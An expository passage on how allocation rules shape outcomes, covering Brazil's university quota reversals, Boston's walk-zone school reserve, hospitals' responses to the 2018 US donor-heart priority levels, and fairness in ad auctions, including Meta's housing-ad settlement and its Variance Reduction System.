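Aygün and Bó obtained the 2013 cut-offs for all five kinds of seat in 3,187 federal programmes. The average cut-offs followed the expected pattern, falling from 666 points for open seats to 628 for seats reserved for applicants who claimed all three disadvantages. But in 1,730 programmes (54%), at least one kind of seat had a higher cut-off than another that required fewer of the same claims. The article's abstract gives a lower figure, "more than 49%".

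In the most common reversal, found in 935 programmes, poor minority applicants faced a higher cut-off than minority applicants who had not claimed a low income. The average gap was about 12 points, which is not trivial because 90% of the cut-offs for open seats lay within a range of about 160 points. In 384 programmes, applicants who claimed only public schooling faced a higher cut-off than the one for open seats.

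In economics at the Federal University of São Paulo, for example, the seats reserved for poor public-school students who did not claim minority status were harder to get than open seats. They had 111 applicants per seat and a cut-off of 733, compared with 42 applicants per seat and a cut-off of 719 for open seats. An applicant for one of these reserved seats with 725 points would have missed out, although the same score was enough for an open seat.

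The reversals show that applicants could gain by hiding a disadvantage, but not how many lost a place by being honest, because Aygün and Bó had no scores for rejected applicants. Some probably lost one, since there were almost 14 candidates per seat. The data also come from the law's first year, when universities could reserve as little as 12.5% of their seats. Aygün and Bó expected reversals to become less common as the reserves grew, but reversals had not disappeared by 2022. In *Projeto de Lei*, a bill to correct the problem, Carvalho (2023) cites a report in the newspaper *Folha de São Paulo* that quota applicants faced higher cut-offs than others in 25% of Sisu courses.

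### Making every claim safe

Aygün and Bó propose that applicants compete for every seat whose requirements they meet. For example, the seat for poor public-school students would go to the highest scorer among everyone who claims both disadvantages, whether or not they also belong to a minority. If nobody qualifies, the seat goes to applicants with other claims before those with none.

In the example, the applicant with 700 points now gets in and the one with 660 does not, regardless of the order in which the programme fills its seats. Aygün and Bó prove that making an additional claim never causes an applicant to lose a place under this rule. They also prove that the rule is fair in the sense that anyone admitted ahead of a rejected applicant has either a higher score or a claim that the rejected applicant did not make. When the rule is combined with a version of deferred acceptance, it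 is also safe for applicants to rank programmes honestly.

The drawback is that the programme may miss its targets for individual categories. In the example, one seat is reserved for applicants who claim only public schooling, but no such applicant gets it. This is unavoidable, since filling every category's quota exactly would mean rejecting the applicant with 700 points. Aygün and Bó argue that the law was meant to help disadvantaged applicants, not to produce an exact mix of them. This seems right, although a legislator who wanted each combination represented could disagree.

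The guarantee depends on two assumptions. The first is that applicants can hide a disadvantage but not invent one. This is reasonable for income and schooling because universities ask for documents. Race is harder to verify because applicants declare it themselves, and Brazil uses committees to check the declarations. The second assumption is that applicants don't care which kind of seat they get. At Indian engineering colleges, the type of seat can determine whether a student gets housing, so some might still prefer to hide their eligibility.

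In *Proposal to change the rules for the occupation of quotas*, Bó and Senkevics (2023) tested an alternative rule on 2019 Sisu records. The rule eliminated unfair rejections and the incentive to hide a disadvantage. The shares of poor and minority students admitted, the average score and the number of applicants who got their first choice did not change significantly. The reform would therefore mainly affect which members of the favoured groups got in, not how many.

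### What the 2023 law changed

Brazil amended its quota law in November 2023. The Ministério da Educação's ordinance, *Portaria nº 2.027, de 16 de novembro de 2023* (2023), sets out the new procedure. All applicants first compete for the open seats. Quota applicants who don't get one then compete for the reserved seats, starting with the broadest category (public school, any income) and ending with the narrowest (poor minority applicants from public schools). The ordinance also covers seats for disabled applicants, which Brazil added in 2016, and new seats for quilombolas, members of communities descended from people who resisted slavery.

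In the eight-seat example, the open seats go to the same four people as before. The public-school seat goes to the applicant with 720 points, the minority seat to the one with 700 and the low-income seat to the one with 680. No low-income minority applicants remain for the last seat, so it goes to the minority applicant with 670. These are the eight people Aygün and Bó's rule would admit, and none of them had to hide their eligibility for a reserved seat.

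The change also raised the limit on how many seats quota applicants can win as a group. Figueiredo points out that separate queues had capped them at the reserved seats in Sisu's main round, because they could not win open seats however high they scored. According to government figures on gov.br (2025), 11,806 quota applicants won open seats in 2024 and 26,515 in 2025. Many would have won a reserved seat under the old rule, so these figures don't measure how many unfair rejections the change avoided. The ministry also amended its rules between the two rounds, which makes the increase hard to interpret.

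Applicants can now safely claim every disadvantage they have, but they still have some reason to be tactical about which programmes they list. The Ministério da Educação's *Edital nº 22, de 26 de dezembro de 2023* (2023), the call for applications for the first round under the new rule, let them list only two programmes and kept provisional cut-offs visible, so listing two very popular programmes was still risky.

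### Boston's walk zone

Boston's reserve had only one criterion, and families had nothing to gain by hiding that they lived near a school. After the city stopped using race in school assignment in 1999, some residents wanted neighbourhood schools and others wanted choice across a wider area. The School Committee compromised by giving children within walking distance priority for half of each school's seats. Yet the share of local children at popular schools stayed around 50%, although they would be expected to win some of the open seats too. In *Reserve Design*, Dur, Kominers and colleagues (2018) attributed this to the order in which the algorithm filled the seats.

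Suppose a school has ten seats and reserves five for children who live in its walk zone. Ten children from the walk zone and ten from outside it apply. Each draws a lottery number from 1 (best) to 20, and the walk-zone children happen to draw the odd numbers.

| Rule | Local children admitted | Other children admitted |
|---|---|---|
| No reserve | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 |
| Five walk-zone seats, filled first | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 |
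| Five walk-zone seats, filled last | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13, 15 | 2, 4 |

When the school fills the walk-zone seats first, they go to the local children with the best numbers, all of whom would have got in anyway. The local children who are left have numbers from 11 upwards and lose every open seat. When the school fills the open seats first, three local children win places there, and the reserve goes to five others. (If the local children had drawn the even numbers, they would have got seven seats instead of eight.)

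Boston filled most of its walk-zone seats first. The city's matching rule was already strategy-proof from 2009 to 2012, so Dur and colleagues could use the lists families submitted in those years to rerun the match under other rules. The table shows the percentage of applicants who got a school in their own walk zone. K1 and K2 are the two kindergarten years.

| Rule | K1 | K2 | Grade 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
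| No walk-zone priority | 46.2% | 47.2% | 39.1% |
| Half the seats, as Boston ran it | 47.2% | 48.5% | 39.7% |
| Half the seats, open seats filled first | 54.8% | 54.5% | 43.2% |
| All seats | 57.4% | 56.5% | 44.5% |

Abolishing the location priority would have changed the assignment of only 3% of K1 applicants, while extending it to every seat would have changed 19%. The priority could therefore have affected many more assignments than it did under the actual reserve. If Boston had filled the open seats first, a reserve of only 5–10% would have produced about the same results as its reserve of 50%.

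A fresh lottery for the open seats would have fixed only part of the problem. Local children would no longer have had the worst lottery numbers, but fewer of them would still have been left to compete. In the ten-seat school, five local children would compete with ten others. Dur and colleagues found that separate lotteries would have raised the walk-zone share in K1 to only 48.4% and left slightly more children unassigned.

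They also prove that moving a reserved seat later in the order, like converting an open seat into a reserved one, leaves a school with at least as many members of the favoured group as before. The total across all schools can occasionally fall, because a child who moves to one school sets off a chain of rejections at others, but this did not happen in the Boston simulations. Figueiredo's simulations for a Brazilian university seem to show the opposite effect, with more public-school students admitted when reserved seats came first. Brazil's overlapping categories may explain the difference, but the result is hard to reconcile with the theorem.

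When the findings became public in Boston, supporters of neighbourhood schools were upset to learn that the reserve, their half of the compromise, had little effect. Supporters of choice wanted to keep the existing order or drop the reserve. The superintendent, Carol Johnson, proposed dropping it because it had not worked as intended and the new home-based menus already favoured nearby schools.

### How large a reserve should be

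Brazil's experience supports a rule that claiming a disadvantage should only add to the seats an applicant can compete for. Boston's supports a requirement to publish the order in which seats are filled along with the number reserved, because the number means little without the order. *Reversing Reserves* (Pathak, Rees-Jones and Sönmez, 2020) explains the difference. Filling reserved seats first guarantees the group a minimum number of places, which has no effect if the group would have reached it anyway. Filling them last gives the group places on top of those it wins in open competition. Many of the 1,013 participants in the paper's survey missed this difference when choosing between reserve systems, which can lead people to support a policy that does little for them.

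Neither rule sets the number of seats to reserve. Reversing Boston's order while keeping its 50% reserve would have moved the walk-zone share in K1 about three-quarters of the way from its level with no priority to its level with priority everywhere. A committee that wanted a result halfway between the two would have needed a reserve smaller than 50%. It would have had to agree on the result first and then work out the reserve size that would produce it.

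Brazil bases its racial reserves on each state's population. Under separate queues, the racial reserve was close to a fixed share of the reserved half. Now that quota applicants can also win open seats, the reserve adds to the places minority applicants win in open competition, so the same percentage can give them a larger share of all places. Evidence can help to decide which groups need their own reserve. Zeidan, Almeida and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and income-based affirmative action in higher education admissions*, conclude from a survey of Brazilian research that racial quotas raised the share of Black students at federal universities and that income quotas alone did not. This is a reason to keep a separate racial reserve, but its size still depends on how much weight a society gives to representation compared with exam scores.

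## Hospitals' responses to the priority rules for donor hearts

In the United States, hospitals apply for donor hearts on their patients' behalf, whereas applicants in Brazil chose which disadvantages to claim. The hospital also chooses the treatment that largely determines a patient's place in the queue. When the priority rule changed in October 2018, hospitals began treating patients who needed a heart differently.

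### From three levels to six

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the national rules for sharing donor organs. A hospital with a transplant programme, known as a transplant centre, lists each patient at a priority level. Patients at higher levels are generally offered organs first, though distance from the donor and waiting time also count.

A patient's level depends mainly on treatment, although it is supposed to reflect how urgently the patient needs a heart. Inotropes are drugs that strengthen the heartbeat. A balloon pump inflates and deflates inside the main artery to help a weak heart. ECMO, the most drastic of these treatments, uses a machine outside the body to do the work of the heart and lungs. An LVAD is an implanted pump that can support a patient for years. The table compares the old levels, as listed in *Recent advances in heart transplantation*, with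 the new ones.

| Treatment | Level before October 2018 | Level since |
|---|---|---|
| ECMO | 1A (highest) | 1 (highest) |
| Balloon pump | 1A | 2 |
| High-dose or multiple inotropes, with monitoring | 1A | 3 |
| LVAD, patient stable | 1B (1A for 30 days) | 4 |
| No qualifying treatment or condition | 2 | 6 |

*Bridging Over Troubled Waters* describes the change as a response to two problems. Level 1A had come to include patients whose urgency differed widely, and centres relied increasingly on exceptions, which let them list a patient at a higher level than the standard criteria allow. The new rule separated Level 1A patients by urgency and offered hearts to levels 1 and 2 over a wider area. For some treatments it also required evidence of shock, such as low blood pressure. Regional boards had previously reviewed exception requests from their own region, but under OPTN (2019) they reviewed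 requests from other regions.

### Treatment as a move in a game

Khazanie and Drazner (2019), in *The Blurred Line Between Gaming and Patient Advocacy*, describe a patient with a weak heart and low blood pressure. Some doctors would consider a balloon pump, which puts the patient at level 2, while others would consider inotropes, which put the patient at level 3. Level 2 has much higher priority. Bradbrook, Lindblad and colleagues, in *Changes to Adult Heart Allocation Improve Candidate Stratification*, found 1,891 transplants for every 100 years that patients spent waiting at level 2, compared with 305 at level 3.

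As in the lender's game, one side commits to a rule and the other responds. A centre that cares only about its own patient will choose the more aggressive treatment if

survival gained from higher priority > survival lost to the treatment's risks.

Balloon pumps can cause bleeding and reduce the blood supply to other organs. The centre decides whether to use one, but the patient bears these risks. Hearts are also scarce, so moving one patient up the queue moves others down, whereas the lender could approve any number of borrowers.

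Suppose two similar patients at different centres are waiting for one heart. Whoever gets it survives, and the other has a 60% chance of surviving until the next one arrives. A balloon pump puts a patient ahead of one on inotropes but lowers that patient's own chance of survival by 4 percentage points. If both have the same treatment, each has an even chance of the heart. (The numbers are invented.)

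| Patient 1's treatment | Patient 2's treatment | Patient 1's chance of survival | Patient 2's chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inotropes | Inotropes | 80% | 80% |
| Balloon pump | Inotropes | 96% | 60% |
| Inotropes | Balloon pump | 60% | 96% |
| Balloon pump | Balloon pump | 76% | 76% |

Each centre improves its patient's chances by using a pump, whatever the other centre does. Both therefore use one, and both patients end up with a 76% chance instead of the 80% they would have had if neither centre had used a pump. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The outcome is worse if patient 1 is in shock and needs the pump. Patient 1 should then be first in line, but patient 2's unnecessary pump reduces patient 1's chance of getting the heart to 50%.

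Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives*, call this the "device game". They describe it as signalling in Spence's sense, where a device shows that a patient is urgent only if its risks deter centres from using it on healthier patients. They argue that the 2018 rule made the reward for using a balloon pump greater than the risk for some patients. ECMO gives patients even higher priority, but Khazanie and Drazner suggest that its dangers may limit its use.

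### What the forecast assumed

Before the change, Colvin, Skeans and colleagues (2016), in *Thoracic Simulated Allocation Modeling (TSAM) of Broader Sharing*, simulated six priority levels combined with wider sharing. They predicted more transplants for the sickest patients, fewer deaths on the waiting list and similar death rates after transplant. The software replayed the records of past patients, donors and offers under the proposed rule, so each patient kept the treatment that doctors had chosen under the old rule.

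Doctors changed the treatments they chose after the priority rules changed. Ran, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Between-center variation in high-priority listing status under the new heart allocation policy*, used patients listed before the change to estimate that 7.0% would be listed at levels 1 and 2, but centres listed 25.5% there. Parker, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Practice Changes at U.S. Transplant Centers*, found that in the first months after the change, listings by exception rose by 12 percentage points, those with balloon pumps by 4 and those with ECMO by 1.2.

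*Use of exception status listing and related outcomes* (Golbus, Ahn and colleagues, 2023) followed 19,213 adults over about three years before and three years after the rule change. The percentages below come from its counts.

| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Balloon pump when first listed | 5.1% | 14.0% |
| ECMO when first listed | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| Implanted pump when first listed | 26.2% | 22.8% |
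| First listed by exception | 3.4% | 17.8% |
| Received a transplant | 58.5% | 67.6% |
| Died waiting, or left the list because of deterioration | 8.8% | 6.0% |

According to CTSNet's *Use of Temporary Mechanical Circulatory Support for Management of Cardiogenic Shock*, the share of patients with shock from heart failure who received mechanical support rose from 25% to 43% at transplant centres and did not change at other hospitals. This difference makes other explanations, such as better technology or sicker patients, less likely. Transplant centres may adopt new devices sooner, but the timing of the increase and the lack of change elsewhere suggest that the rule caused it.

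Some patients also received balloon pumps that were unlikely to help their condition. *Impact of the new heart allocation policy* covers patients with congenital heart disease or with heart muscle that is too stiff or too thick. Most were at level 4 when listed but at level 2 by the time of their transplant, apparently because of these pumps. They got hearts sooner, and their short-term results were no worse.

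### Exceptions as a second route

OPTN had expected the new criteria to reduce exceptions, but Golbus, Ahn and colleagues (2022) reported in *The New Heart Allocation Policy Has Increased Listing by Exception* that the share of transplants performed under an exception rose from 6.5% to 31.9%. The first figure counts only exceptions at level 1A, while the second covers levels 1 to 4. In a later study, they counted every level in both periods and still found a more than threefold rise, from 10.0% to 32.3%.

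The review boards did little to stop this, approving 95.7% of initial requests after the change. In 22.8% of the 184 cases they declined, the patient received a transplant while still at the requested level. Requests went to other regions partly to keep reviewers from judging patients who competed with their own for hearts. This may also have removed a reason to refuse, but approval rates from before the change are not available for comparison.

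A high approval rate could also mean that most requests had merit. Golbus and colleagues found that patients listed by exception had weaker hearts after the change than before it, so centres were not simply requesting exceptions for healthier people. At level 1, patients with an exception were 40% less likely at any given time to die or deteriorate than those who met the standard criteria. Either they were less ill, or the standard group was at higher risk because more of its patients were on ECMO. *Are exceptions justified in the current heart allocation system?* also finds fewer deaths among exception patients at levels 1 and 2. But their death rate was closer to that of other patients at the same level than to that of patients at lower levels, so moving them down would have been a mistake.

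### Who gained and who lost

Under the old rule, a patient's prospects already depended heavily on the centre. Cardiovascular Business' *JACC study* describes research in which patients at the centres with the most aggressive treatment waited a median of 146 days for a heart, compared with 412 days at the least aggressive, and more of them survived. After 2018, Ran and colleagues found more high-priority listings than expected at 91 of 96 centres, after adjusting for differences between patients. The excess ranged from 4.8 to 50.4 percentage points. Patients at centres with a small excess were therefore competing with similar patients whom other centres had listed at a higher priority.

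The change in exceptions was more favourable for Black patients. Before 2018, they made up 23.3% of standard listings but only 9.5% of listings by exception. Afterwards, they made up 24.1% of standard listings and 27.5% of listings by exception. With other characteristics held equal, a Black patient's odds of being listed by exception went from 62% below a white patient's to 28% above. Exceptions are only one route to a heart, so these figures do not show that access became equal overall.

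Stable patients with LVADs lost the most priority, going from the second-highest level to level 4 by default. *Complications and Status Upgrades among Adult Heart Transplant Candidates with Durable LVADs* links this change to a fall in LVAD implants and a rise in temporary devices. The rule may therefore lead doctors to choose a device that keeps patients in hospital over one that lets them live at home.

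The evidence on income is less direct. The American Heart Association's *Ethical Considerations for Heart Organ Allocation* warns that recent policies and technologies have widened sharing but also added costs and barriers. The effect of money is easiest to see among patients who register at more than one centre.

### The case for the doctors

Khazanie and Drazner object to the word "gaming" because a doctor's first duty is to the patient, and a doctor who reads the rules strictly puts that patient at a disadvantage when other doctors do not. They also find "advocacy" inadequate, since centres gain income and reputation from performing more transplants. In the two-patient example, a doctor whose only motive is the patient's survival still chooses the pump. Appeals to professional ethics are unlikely to solve the problem, because the duty to the patient helps cause it.

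*Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival* reports that death or deterioration on the waiting list became less common among high-urgency patients who were not on ECMO, while survival three years after transplant stayed about the same. Figures for one priority group can mislead, because a group's death rate falls when centres add less seriously ill patients to it. In *Survival trends in heart transplant patients supported on ECMO and IABP*, survival at 1,000 days among transplant patients who had been on ECMO rose from 71.1% to 81.0%, but the later patients may have got hearts sooner or been healthier to begin with.

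The fall in deaths from 8.8% to 6.0% in Golbus and colleagues' data is better evidence because it covers every level. But the number of transplants rose by 15% while the number of patients hardly changed, which would have reduced deaths under almost any rule. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the main outcomes despite its mistaken assumption about treatment. Nobody can tell from these figures whether deaths would have fallen further if centres had not escalated treatment.

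### Incentives beyond the choice of device

Anagnostides and colleagues released their position paper in February 2026 and revised it in May. They argue that machine learning cannot produce a good allocation rule if it learns from past records and ignores how centres will respond. To limit the device game, they propose giving less weight to features that centres can easily change, and auditing device use at random, with a penalty when a board finds no clinical justification. If a centre gains g from an unjustified device and faces a penalty F with probability p, the audit deters it when

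p × F > g.

With a 5% chance of an audit, the penalty must be more than 20 times the gain to deter misuse. But a penalty that large could make doctors hesitate to use a pump on a patient who needs one. Anagnostides and colleagues themselves warn that badly designed audits could backfire.

Centres also respond to how regulators judge them. A national registry rates them twice a year on deaths among waiting patients, speed of transplant and one-year survival of the transplanted organ. A centre with a poor rating can lose its insurance contracts or certification, which gives it a reason to avoid risky patients and hearts. A centre can also protect its record by taking a dying patient off the list. About 20% of heart candidates from 2010 to 2024 left the list for reasons other than transplant or death. Centres described more than a third of these candidates as too sick and gave the reason for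 nearly a third as "other". Many removals may have been sound medical decisions, but no one can check this from the records.

Anagnostides and colleagues also found a small rise in transplants and acceptance of hearts in May, just after a reporting period closes in April. This would be consistent with centres delaying risky operations until the next period. However, they do not link a similar rise to the end of another reporting period in October. They acknowledge that establishing a cause would take further work. Their proposals include continuous monitoring, better adjustment for risk, and credits for centres that accept more hearts.

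Multiple listing lets a patient register at several centres, which gives them access to more donor hearts. It requires extra medical evaluations and the means to reach a distant hospital quickly, sometimes by private plane. Only 2.16% of heart patients did this. Of these, 80% got a transplant and 0.9% died waiting, compared with 73% and 5.9% of the other patients. These gaps probably overstate the benefit, since a patient has to live long enough, and be well enough, to register a second time. Limiting each patient to one registration would remove the advantage, but it might harm patients who are unusually hard to match.

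Another problem is how OPTN decides what should count. It plans to replace the levels with a score, and it sets the weights by asking patients, doctors and anyone else interested to compare pairs of factors, such as blood type and distance. Anagnostides and colleagues point out that small rural centres gain from wider sharing and urban ones lose, so their staff have reason to skew their answers. They also question a survey that gave 13.9% of the weight to having previously donated an organ, which does not indicate medical urgency. Respondents may not have been strategic in that case, since they may believe that past donors deserve something in return. Anagnostides and colleagues propose asking people about goals, such as how to balance total years of life against equal access, and using a computer to find the weights that best achieve them.

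Anagnostides and colleagues concede that discretion can correct a crude rule when a doctor sees a danger that the criteria do not cover. They also accept that clinicians who do not understand or trust a new rule may keep trying to game it, as many families did under strategy-proof school matching. Still, some evidence suggests that oversight works. The regional organisations that recover organs may skip the official order when an organ might otherwise go to waste, and they did so in 20% of allocations in 2024. After federal scrutiny began in 2025, the share fell to 9% by early 2026.

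### Where reform stands

OPTN has so far adjusted the six priority levels but has not replaced them. It approved moving patients to level 3 after six years on an LVAD and to level 2 after eight, which many patients and centres considered too slow. OPTN's *Guidance and policy addressing adult heart allocation* gives centres a template for level 2 exception requests and raises the question of what the number of requests suggests about the levels. Centres must also provide physiological measurements to justify using devices, but the University of Michigan IHPI, a health policy institute, notes that patients who do not need emergency treatment often meet the current thresholds. It recommends stricter thresholds and a risk score that excludes treatments.

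The planned replacement, called continuous distribution, would rank patients by points for medical urgency, biology, access and efficiency. OPTN's board approved the approach for all organs in December 2018, and OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Hearts Update, Summer 2024* (2024) reports on an exercise in which people set priorities for hearts. A continuous score would remove the sharp jump between levels 3 and 2, but hospitals would still have an incentive to escalate treatment if devices still earned many points.

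Researchers have developed a measure of urgency that depends more on laboratory results. Periop Leader (2024) reports a test on the records of 16,905 patients. In pairs of one patient who died within six weeks and one who did not, the new score ranked the patient who died as more urgent 79% of the time, compared with 68% for the six levels. The score did not affect anyone's priority when these records were made, so its accuracy could fall once it does, though blood results are probably harder for hospitals to change than treatments. Lyden, White and Parker, in *Exploring a New Framework for US Heart Allocation*, note that OPTN's heart committee heard the proposal in March 2024. UChicago Medicine's *Updating allocation algorithms could help donor hearts reach the transplant patients* cautions that the proposal still needs further validation and approval from several committees.

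Problems with the lung policy, the first to use continuous distribution, may slow the same reform for hearts. In October 2025, HRSA, the federal agency in charge of the network, found that allocations outside the official order had risen under the new lung policy (*Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*). In February, OPTN's executive committee discussed priorities that included an emergency revision of the lung policy but nothing specific to heart allocation (OPTN, 2026). In May 2026, Anagnostides and colleagues still described the heart version as in development and the six priority levels as in force.

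## Ad auctions that skew who sees housing and job ads

People who might want an advertised job or flat have nobody acting for them, unlike patients in the contest for donor hearts, who each have a hospital. When a platform such as Facebook has space to show a user an ad, it holds an automatic auction among the advertisers who want to reach that user, and the user rarely learns which ads lost. An employer can ask the platform to reach everyone and still reach mostly men, because the result also depends on what other advertisers bid and on whom the platform expects to respond.

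### How the auction chooses an ad

An advertiser supplies the ad, chooses a target audience, sets a budget and names a goal, such as views or clicks. The platform then bids on the advertiser's behalf. On Facebook, the ad with the highest "total value" wins. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula as

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score.

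The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this user will do what the advertiser wants. Meta, which owns Facebook, controls all three numbers through machine learning and does not show them to the advertiser.

These predictions can skew an audience on their own. Suppose an ad for forestry jobs bids $1 per click, and the platform predicts that 3% of men and 1% of women will click. Leaving quality aside, the ad is worth 3 cents when the user is a man and 1 cent when the user is a woman. A rival ad worth 2 cents for everybody then wins every woman and loses every man, although the employer would have paid the same for a click from anyone. (The numbers in this example and the next ones are invented.)

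Competition can have the same effect without any predictions. Suppose an employer bids 2 cents to show a job ad to anyone, while a clothing company bids 3 cents to reach a woman and 1 cent to reach a man. The clothing company outbids the employer for every woman, so only men see the job ad. The employer values everyone equally, and the clothing company has an ordinary reason to prefer women.

Finocchiaro and colleagues use advertising to show why neither auction theory nor fair machine learning is enough alone. Auction designers usually take the predictions as given, even though the software may have learned them from advertisers' past biased choices. Machine learning tests can check whether the predictions are equally good for men and women, but they would not detect that the job ad competes against a stronger rival ad when the viewer is a woman.

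### Facebook's own contribution

Before 2019, researchers had seen skewed audiences but could not identify the cause. Lambrecht and Tucker, for instance, advertised careers in science and technology and found that more men than women saw the ads, although women were more likely to click. They suspected that women were more expensive to reach. In *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Korolova and colleagues tested this by running one ad on Facebook with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up over 55% of the audience at very low budgets and under 45% at high ones. An employer with little money may therefore miss women simply because other advertisers outbid it.

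To measure the effect of an ad's content, the researchers ran different ads at the same time with the same budget and targeting. An ad for bodybuilding went to an audience that was more than 75% male on average, and one for cosmetics to an audience that was more than 90% female. Most of the difference came from the picture. When the researchers swapped the pictures after six and a half hours, the two audiences reversed within an hour, although men and women had not noticeably changed how often they clicked.

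This suggested that Facebook's software was analyzing the pictures before users reacted to them. Ali and colleagues checked this by making pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square but a computer could still read the image. In a test open to all American users, invisible pictures with stereotypically male themes reached an audience that was about 60% male, compared with about 45% for female themes. The visible versions reached about the same audiences. Since viewers could not tell the invisible pictures apart, their reactions could not explain the difference.

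The researchers then advertised eleven kinds of job, using five pictures for each. Facebook does not report the race of an ad's audience, so they used voter records from North Carolina to build an audience in which the white and Black voters lived in different parts of the state. The location of the views then indicated race. All the job ads had the same target audience, and most of their settings were identical, but in the most extreme cases:

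- ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white
- ads for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85% female
- ads for taxi drivers reached an audience that was 75% Black.

Audiences for housing ads also varied, from 51% Black to more than 72% Black. A generic ad that linked to Google had an audience near the top of this range, so some housing ads had audiences with a noticeably smaller share of Black users than an ad with no housing content.

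Ali and colleagues tested particular ads that aimed for clicks, and do not claim to know how housing or job ads perform in general. About 10% of the views in the race tests came from outside the chosen areas. The experiments do not show whether Facebook's predictions were wrong. If men do click on lumber jobs more often, an accurate prediction will produce a skewed audience, and an advertiser that pays for clicks will have little reason to complain, even though women who would have applied don't see the ad.

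### Limiting the skew within the auction

Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2019), in *Toward Controlling Discrimination in Online Ad Auctions*, let the platform maximise its revenue subject to limits on each ad's audience. For advertiser i and user type j, such as women, the limits are

ℓᵢⱼ ≤ (type j's share of the people who see i's ad) ≤ uᵢⱼ.

They prove that, when bids are independent and follow well-behaved distributions, the best truthful auction has a simple form. The platform adjusts each ad's bid for revenue, then adds a fixed amount αᵢⱼ that depends on the advertiser and the type of user. The ad with the highest total wins, and advertisers still have no reason to misstate what a view is worth to them.

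To see how the added amounts work, suppose 100 women and 100 men visit the platform. The job ad still bids 2 cents for everyone, but the clothing ad's bids are now spread evenly from 1 to 5 cents for women and from 0 to 2 cents for men. For simplicity, the score is the bid, and the winner pays the lowest bid that would have won. The platform can make the job ad's audience half female by adding 1 cent to the ad's score for women and subtracting 1 cent for men.

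| Rule | Women who see the job ad | Men who see it | Total | Average price per view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 25 | 100 | 125 | 1.10 cents |
| Half of the audience must be women | 50 | 50 | 100 | 1.25 cents |

The job ad now reaches twice as many women but half as many men. It reaches fewer people in total, and each one costs more. The limit permits this because it applies to each group's share of the audience, not to the audience's size. The platform could instead keep all 100 men by giving the job ad a much larger bonus for women, but the clothing ad would then lose every woman, even though its advertiser values most of them more than the job advertiser does.

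Celis and colleagues tested their method on bids for search keywords at Yahoo in 2002–03. They treated each pair of related keywords as two types of user and studied 3,282 pairs for which the ordinary auction gave very unequal results. Requiring each advertiser to win both keywords equally often cost the platform less than 5% of its revenue on average and hardly changed the overall distribution of wins among advertisers. These results are encouraging, but keywords are only stand-ins for groups of people, and the test assumes that advertisers would bid as before. A platform would also have to know, or estimate, which group each user belongs to.

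A limit on groups still lets the platform choose which women see the job ad. This can be useful, since an employer may reasonably bid more for women who are looking for work, but it also lets the platform treat similar users differently for arbitrary reasons. Chawla and Jagadeesan address that problem in *Individual fairness in advertising auctions through inverse proportionality* (2022). An ordinary auction has the same kind of sharp jump as the lender's cut-off. If the clothing ad's bid for a user rises from 1.9 to 2.1 cents, that user goes from being certain to see the job ad to being certain not to.

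One way to smooth the jump is to show each ad with a probability proportional to its bid. The same small change then lowers the chance of seeing the job ad only from 51% to 49%. More generally, if each ad's bids for two users differ by at most 10%, those users' chances of seeing either ad differ by less than 5 percentage points. In the original example, where the clothing ad bids 3 cents for women and 1 cent for men, the job ad now goes to 40% of women and 67% of men, instead of to no women and all men.

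This much smoothing loses the platform a lot of revenue. The platform earns 3 cents from one view by a woman and one by a man if the higher bidder wins and pays the lower bid. It earns only about 1.5 cents if chances of winning are proportional to bids and prices keep honest bidding the best strategy. A rule that favours the higher bid more strongly would lose less revenue but allow larger differences between similar users.

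### Fair ads that combine into an unfair whole

Neither design guarantees that users get a fair mix of ads. Imana and colleagues cite a result by Dwork and Ilvento that fair components do not necessarily make a fair system. One reason is that the standard for which users count as similar depends on what is being advertised. A man and a woman with the same qualifications are alike to an employer but may not be alike to a clothing company. Each advertiser would treat users fairly by its own standard if it were the only advertiser on the platform. When the two compete for the same ad space, the clothing company's reasonable preference for women determines which of two equally qualified people sees the job ad.

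The same thing can happen when every ad is for a job and has a balanced audience. Suppose two employers each reach 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women. If their ads reach different men but the same women, all 100 men see at least one job ad, while only 50 women do. This could happen if other advertisers compete hard for half of the women, so that both employers win only the other half. An auditor who checked either ad alone would find equal numbers of men and women. To detect the problem, the auditor would have to count the job ads each person saw across all employers.

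### What Meta agreed to do

The remedy that Meta adopted also checks ads one at a time. It followed years of complaints about housing ads, which began when ProPublica revealed that Facebook let advertisers exclude African Americans. In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act and announced a settlement the same day. Meta agreed to pay $115,054, the maximum civil penalty under the act, and to stop using a tool that found audiences for housing ads by looking for people similar to those on an advertiser's list. It also agreed to build a system to make the audience that sees a housing ad more like the audience the advertiser chose.

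Meta (2023) calls this the Variance Reduction System. It works in three steps:

1. It estimates each group's "eligible ratio". This is the group's share of all the ad views that users in the chosen audience had over the past 30 days, so people who use Facebook more count for more.
2. Once enough people have seen the ad, it measures each group's "delivery ratio", which is the group's share of the views of that ad.
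3. If the two differ, it raises or lowers a multiplier on the ad's bid in later auctions, depending on the user. It then measures again and keeps adjusting throughout the campaign.

The multiplier has much the same purpose as the fixed amounts that Celis and colleagues add to scores, except that the system learned to set it by trial and error on past data. To protect privacy, the system uses a numerical summary of the user and group totals with random noise added, and does not receive any individual's gender or race. Meta estimates race from surnames and postal codes.

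The settlement measures the remaining gap by what it calls variance:

variance = ½ × the sum over groups of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|.

If men and women each make up 50% of an ad's eligible audience but 60% of its views go to women, the variance is 10%. If 90% of the views went to men, the variance would be 40%. The targets set the share of housing ads that must stay within a given variance.

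| Requirement | Ads with at least 300 views | Ads with at least 1,000 views |
|---|---|---|
| Gender variance of 10% or less | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| Gender variance of 5% or less | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Race variance of 10% or less | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Race variance of 5% or less | 56.8% | 61.0% |

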